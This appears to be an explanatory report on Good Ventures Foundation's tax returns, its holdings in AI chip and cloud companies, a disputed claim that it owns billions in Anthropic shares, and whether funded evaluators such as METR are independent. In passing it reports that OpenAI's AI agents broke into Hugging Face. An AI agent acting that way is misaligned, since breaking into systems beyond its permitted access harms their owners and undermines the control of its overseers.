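| How much did all of Open Philanthropy's donors give? | Its annual reviews, since both the database and the return leave out most outside donors |

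## What have journalists and critics concluded from the returns, and are they right?

Most published conclusions about Good Ventures' AI funding come from the grants database, interviews or the couple's own statements. Few writers cite the tax returns. The returns confirm that the foundation paid large sums to policy organisations in Washington, and that by 2023 it owned a lot of stock in companies that profit from AI. They do not yet support the most serious charge, that the foundation holds over $7bn of shares in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and that the groups testing Anthropic's models therefore lack independence.

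### Press reports and funding totals

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. In December it reported that RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Neither article could have used the return for the year to June 2023, because an officer signed it only in May 2024. The reporters had to rely on the grants database and what the organisations disclosed.

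The return later confirmed the financial part of the story, with $11.8m for Horizon and $26.7m for RAND. Readers cannot use it to check the political part, because it cannot show whether the funder had any say in RAND's work.

Analysts who estimate total AI safety funding also tend to use the database, because it sorts grants by cause. For example, Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) took Open Philanthropy's share from it. These estimates share the database's limitations, and adding the foundation's payments to them would count most of the money twice.

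Press totals for the couple's giving are much higher than those in the returns. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put it at more than $4bn, including more than $600m in 2025. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts it at more than $5bn "through their foundation, Good Ventures". But the foundation had disbursed only $1.63bn by June 2024, and another year at the same rate would bring the total to about $2bn. Its total liabilities were $175m in June 2024, according to ProPublica, so unpaid promises cannot explain the gap.

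If the press totals are roughly right, about half or more of the couple's giving went through other bodies, such as the older Good Ventures organisation and donor-advised funds. The share for AI grants could be higher or lower, so a total based on the foundation's returns is a poor guide to the couple's total spending on AI safety.

The OECD profile of the foundation covers only development finance. It cites neither the returns nor the database, and has no figure for AI safety. Subtracting its figures from the foundation's total disbursements does not give a reliable upper limit for AI. The profile's figure for 2024 is $203.4m, which would leave about $170m of the $377m the foundation disbursed in the year to June 2024 for everything else, including AI. But the profile also reports a fall of 36.5% in real terms from 2023, which implies about $320m for that year. The foundation disbursed roughly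 $360m for all purposes in calendar 2023, and the remaining $40m is too little to cover its grants for AI, animal welfare, biosecurity and effective altruism. The OECD is probably including money from the couple's other bodies or dating payments differently.

### Shares in companies that profit from AI

More recently, Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which has a $36m grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock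 market.

Stan's figures come from Berger's interview with Semafor and mostly concern donors who have not yet given. Readers can use the returns to test a narrower claim about the money the foundation already had. Good Ventures Foundation's return for the year to June 2023 lists every company whose shares it held directly on the last day of that year. Six of those companies made up almost half of the total.

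| Company | Connection with AI | Value on 30 June 2023 | Share of all company stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing; major investor in OpenAI | $280.6m | 11.6% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | $278.3m | 11.5% |
| TSMC | Manufactures chips | $226.4m | 9.4% |
| Alphabet | Owns Google and its AI laboratory | $192.8m | 8.0% |
| ASML | Makes chip-making machines | $135.3m | 5.6% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | $68.1m | 2.8% |
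| **Total** | | **$1,181.6m** | **48.9%** |

The foundation held a further $307m in ten companies, including AMD, Lam Research and Arista, that supply chips, chip-making tools, chip-design software or data-centre networking equipment. With these included, the total is 62% of its company stock.

This looks like a deliberate bet on AI hardware and cloud computing. A fund that followed the market would have held about as much Apple as Microsoft, since they were the two most valuable companies in the world, but the foundation had only $6.8m of Apple. It held no Meta shares, although Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. The foundation's holdings of company stock grew from $881m to $2.41bn during the year, so it may have bought some of these shares with the proceeds of Moskovitz's gift in June 2023. Its best-paid investment manager was Value Aligned Research Advisors, a Princeton firm that received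 $1.56m, but the return doesn't show which manager chose which shares.

Even so, the foundation's grants did not depend heavily on AI companies. The six holdings made up a fifth of its total assets. If all six had lost half their value, the foundation would have lost about $590m but would still have had enough for 16 years of grants at that year's rate. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also earned most of their money from products that had little to do with the AI models that safety groups study.

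The return does not list Anthropic by name. The foundation listed some private companies that it held directly, including Impossible Foods ($88.9m) and the fusion company Helion Energy ($27.0m), so it would probably have listed a direct holding in Anthropic too. An indirect holding could be part of the $173.3m of venture capital, which the return reports as a single total. It could also be part of the $847.1m of private equity or the $353.2m of hedge funds.

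### Where did the couple's Anthropic shares go?

Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors, but they held the shares outside the foundation until early 2025. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of a New York Times report published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed. According to the report, the couple moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from its sale. The stake would be worth billions of dollars at the listing. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the non-profit.

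The latest return that ProPublica lists covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The return for the year to June 2025 should show whether Good Ventures Foundation received the shares. If it did, Schedule B would give the date and value of the gift, and the list of investments would probably name Anthropic. Kindora appears to report income of $2.6bn for that year, which could include a large gift of shares but could equally consist of other gifts and investment gains.

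Other organizations could have received the shares, and the choice of recipient affects what the public can see and how fast the money must be paid out.

| Possible holder | What its public filings would show | Minimum annual payout |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | The donor, date and value of the gift, and the investment | About 5% of investment assets |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | A jump in assets, usually without the donor's name | None |
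| A donor-advised fund | Only the combined assets of the charity that hosts it | None |

There is weak evidence that the shares did not go to the foundation. US tax law generally limits the deduction for giving unlisted shares to a private foundation to what the donor paid for them, while a gift to a public charity can earn a deduction for the full market value. For an early investor, that difference would be very large. The spokesman would also have had little reason to avoid naming the foundation if its own return was about to reveal the gift. Neither point is conclusive, because the couple may not have needed the deduction and the spokesman may have preferred not to discuss the gift.

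### Does the foundation hold $7bn of Anthropic stock?

In September 2026, Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X (kevinnbass, 2026) that Moskovitz had put the shares into Good Ventures Foundation, where they made up most of its portfolio. He valued them at $500m early in 2025 and more than $7.7bn about 16 months later. The post cites no tax return for this and refers readers to a follow-up post for evidence.

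His valuation of the stake is plausible. It is about 15 times the $500m, and Anthropic's valuation grew by a similar factor, from $61.5bn in March 2025 to the $965bn that the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported. He may have multiplied the $500m by that growth. That method overstates the stake, because Anthropic issued new shares during this period and each issue reduced the percentage that existing investors owned. In September 2025 alone, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13bn at a valuation of $183bn, which would have cut every earlier stake by about 7%.

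The stake probably became more valuable after his post. At the listing valuation of $1.5tn, the same method gives about $12bn before allowing for new shares. If the $500m figure is right and the non-profit has not sold, the stake is very likely worth more than $7bn. But Bass's claim about which non-profit owns it goes beyond the public evidence.

His claim that the shares were most of the foundation's portfolio is nearly right, but only if the foundation holds them. The foundation had $7.94bn in June 2024, before the transfer. Adding $7.7bn would make Anthropic 49% of the total, or about 45% using Kindora's apparent figure for June 2025. At the listing price, Anthropic's share could well be more than half.

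### Does this make METR dependent on Anthropic?

Bass mainly criticizes METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He writes that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He argues that METR's funders would collapse if Anthropic did, so METR cannot harm the company without risking its own funding.

METR began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team and became independent in late 2023. The foundation paid the Center $1.25m in the year to June 2023 for "research related to AI alignment", and some of that may have supported the team. METR does not appear among the large payments that Kindora lists for what seems to be the year to June 2025, so it probably received no single payment of $1.49m or more from the foundation that year. It could still have received smaller grants, or money from another of the couple's organizations.

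METR says it relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. One of its largest grants came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. A donor's tax return might not show that a gift made that way went to METR.

Even if METR received a lot of money from the foundation, the "payroll" comparison would be wrong. A grant from an Anthropic shareholder is not a payment from Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot cut it off after a critical report. The claim that METR's funders would collapse with Anthropic is also wrong for this foundation. Before the transfer, it had enough assets for 21 years of giving at the rate of the year to June 2024. If it received the Anthropic shares and they became worthless, it would have roughly what it had before the transfer.

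A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Any funder with billions of dollars in Anthropic can give away more when the share price rises, so grantees who hope for larger grants have some reason to want the price to rise. We would have to assess from METR's reports whether this affects its judgement. A tax return can show who paid METR and what the payer owned, but not whether METR softened a finding.

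The same applies to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass accuses of spreading alarm about AI with money from the same donors. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the center would give $10m by the end of 2027 to fund coverage of AI in mainstream and independent media. The foundation's returns might list a grant to Tarbell, but they would not list the newsrooms Tarbell supports or show whether the money changed their reporting.

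### The couple's reply and the conflict-of-interest rules

In the statement Jacobine reproduces, Moskovitz said he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". He said AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He had been a board observer at the company, which let him attend meetings but not vote.

Giving away the shares is a good answer to the charge that the couple stand to make money from them, but it does not address the years before 2025, when they owned the shares themselves and also oversaw AI grants. The foundation's return would not have revealed this conflict, because it does not cover the directors' private investments.

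Moskovitz's call to slow down is some evidence that he is not trying to protect Anthropic's share price, since investors in a fast-growing company seldom ask it to grow more slowly. But he asked the whole industry to slow down, which would not necessarily put Anthropic at a disadvantage. We also can't infer much from his call about the incentives of the non-profit that now owns the stake.

The returns contain a better-documented link that Bass's post does not mention. They list Divesh Makan as one of the foundation's three directors until at least June 2024. Anthropic's September 2025 funding announcement quoted a Divesh Makan who was a partner at ICONIQ, the investment firm that led the round. The two are almost certainly the same person. If he was still a director at the time, he had both formal authority over the foundation's AI grants and a professional interest in Anthropic's success.

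The return for the year to June 2023 also lists Tuna, Moskovitz and Makan as each owning at least 10% of an entity in which the foundation holds at least 10%. It does not name the entity or entities. The most likely explanation is an investment partnership, and nothing in the return connects it with Anthropic.

Form 990-PF requires foundations to report self-dealing, such as sales or loans between a foundation and its insiders, and Good Ventures Foundation reported none. The self-dealing rules would not prevent it from funding a group that evaluates a company in which it or its directors own shares. Unlike the ordinary Form 990, Form 990-PF has no question about whether the filer has a conflict-of-interest policy.

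Disclosure is the main safeguard outside the tax rules. When Open Philanthropy described its OpenAI grant in 2017, for example, it disclosed that its then executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Naming the non-profit that owns the Anthropic shares would follow that practice and let outsiders check which AI safety groups the non-profit funds.

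Outside scrutiny paid for directly by AI companies would involve a much stronger conflict of interest than scrutiny funded by a foundation that owns some of their shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* includes the remark that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Funding from governments or from donors without AI wealth would avoid both conflicts, if enough of it were available.

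### What the share listing changes

Anthropic's listing strengthens the argument about dependence, though mostly because of other donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

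If much of this money goes to AI safety, the field will depend less on Good Ventures and more on wealth from a single company. That risk is familiar to potential recipients. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, they still remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in 2022 wiped out a major source of grants. The new giving will appear in Good Ventures' returns only if the donors send their money through the foundation.

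Good Ventures is already giving more. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving would commit $4.5bn to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028. That averages $1.5bn a year, four times what the foundation disbursed for all causes in the year to June 2024. The announcement came 11 days after the listing but does not mention the Anthropic shares. It attributes the increase to the couple's wish to spend faster and to an expected rise in funding from Good Ventures and others.

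This money is for global health, which counts against the theory that Anthropic's growth mainly finances AI safety groups. It could also reduce AI's share of the foundation's grants even if the amount given to AI rises. GiveWell will receive $2bn of it to make its own malaria grants, so any return that includes those payments should list GiveWell rather than the final recipients.

If the foundation owns the Anthropic shares, the law may require it to give money away faster. A $12bn stake would add almost $600m a year to its minimum payout, more than it disbursed in total in the year to June 2024. The effects would appear gradually in its returns, assuming it keeps filing about ten and a half months after its year ends.

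| Return | Likely filing date | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2025 | May 2026 | Whether the foundation received Anthropic shares, and their value at the time |
| Year to June 2026 | May 2027 | The value of any shares shortly before the listing, and the start of the larger payments to global health |
| Year to June 2027 | May 2028 | Any sales after the listing, and the first effects on AI grants |
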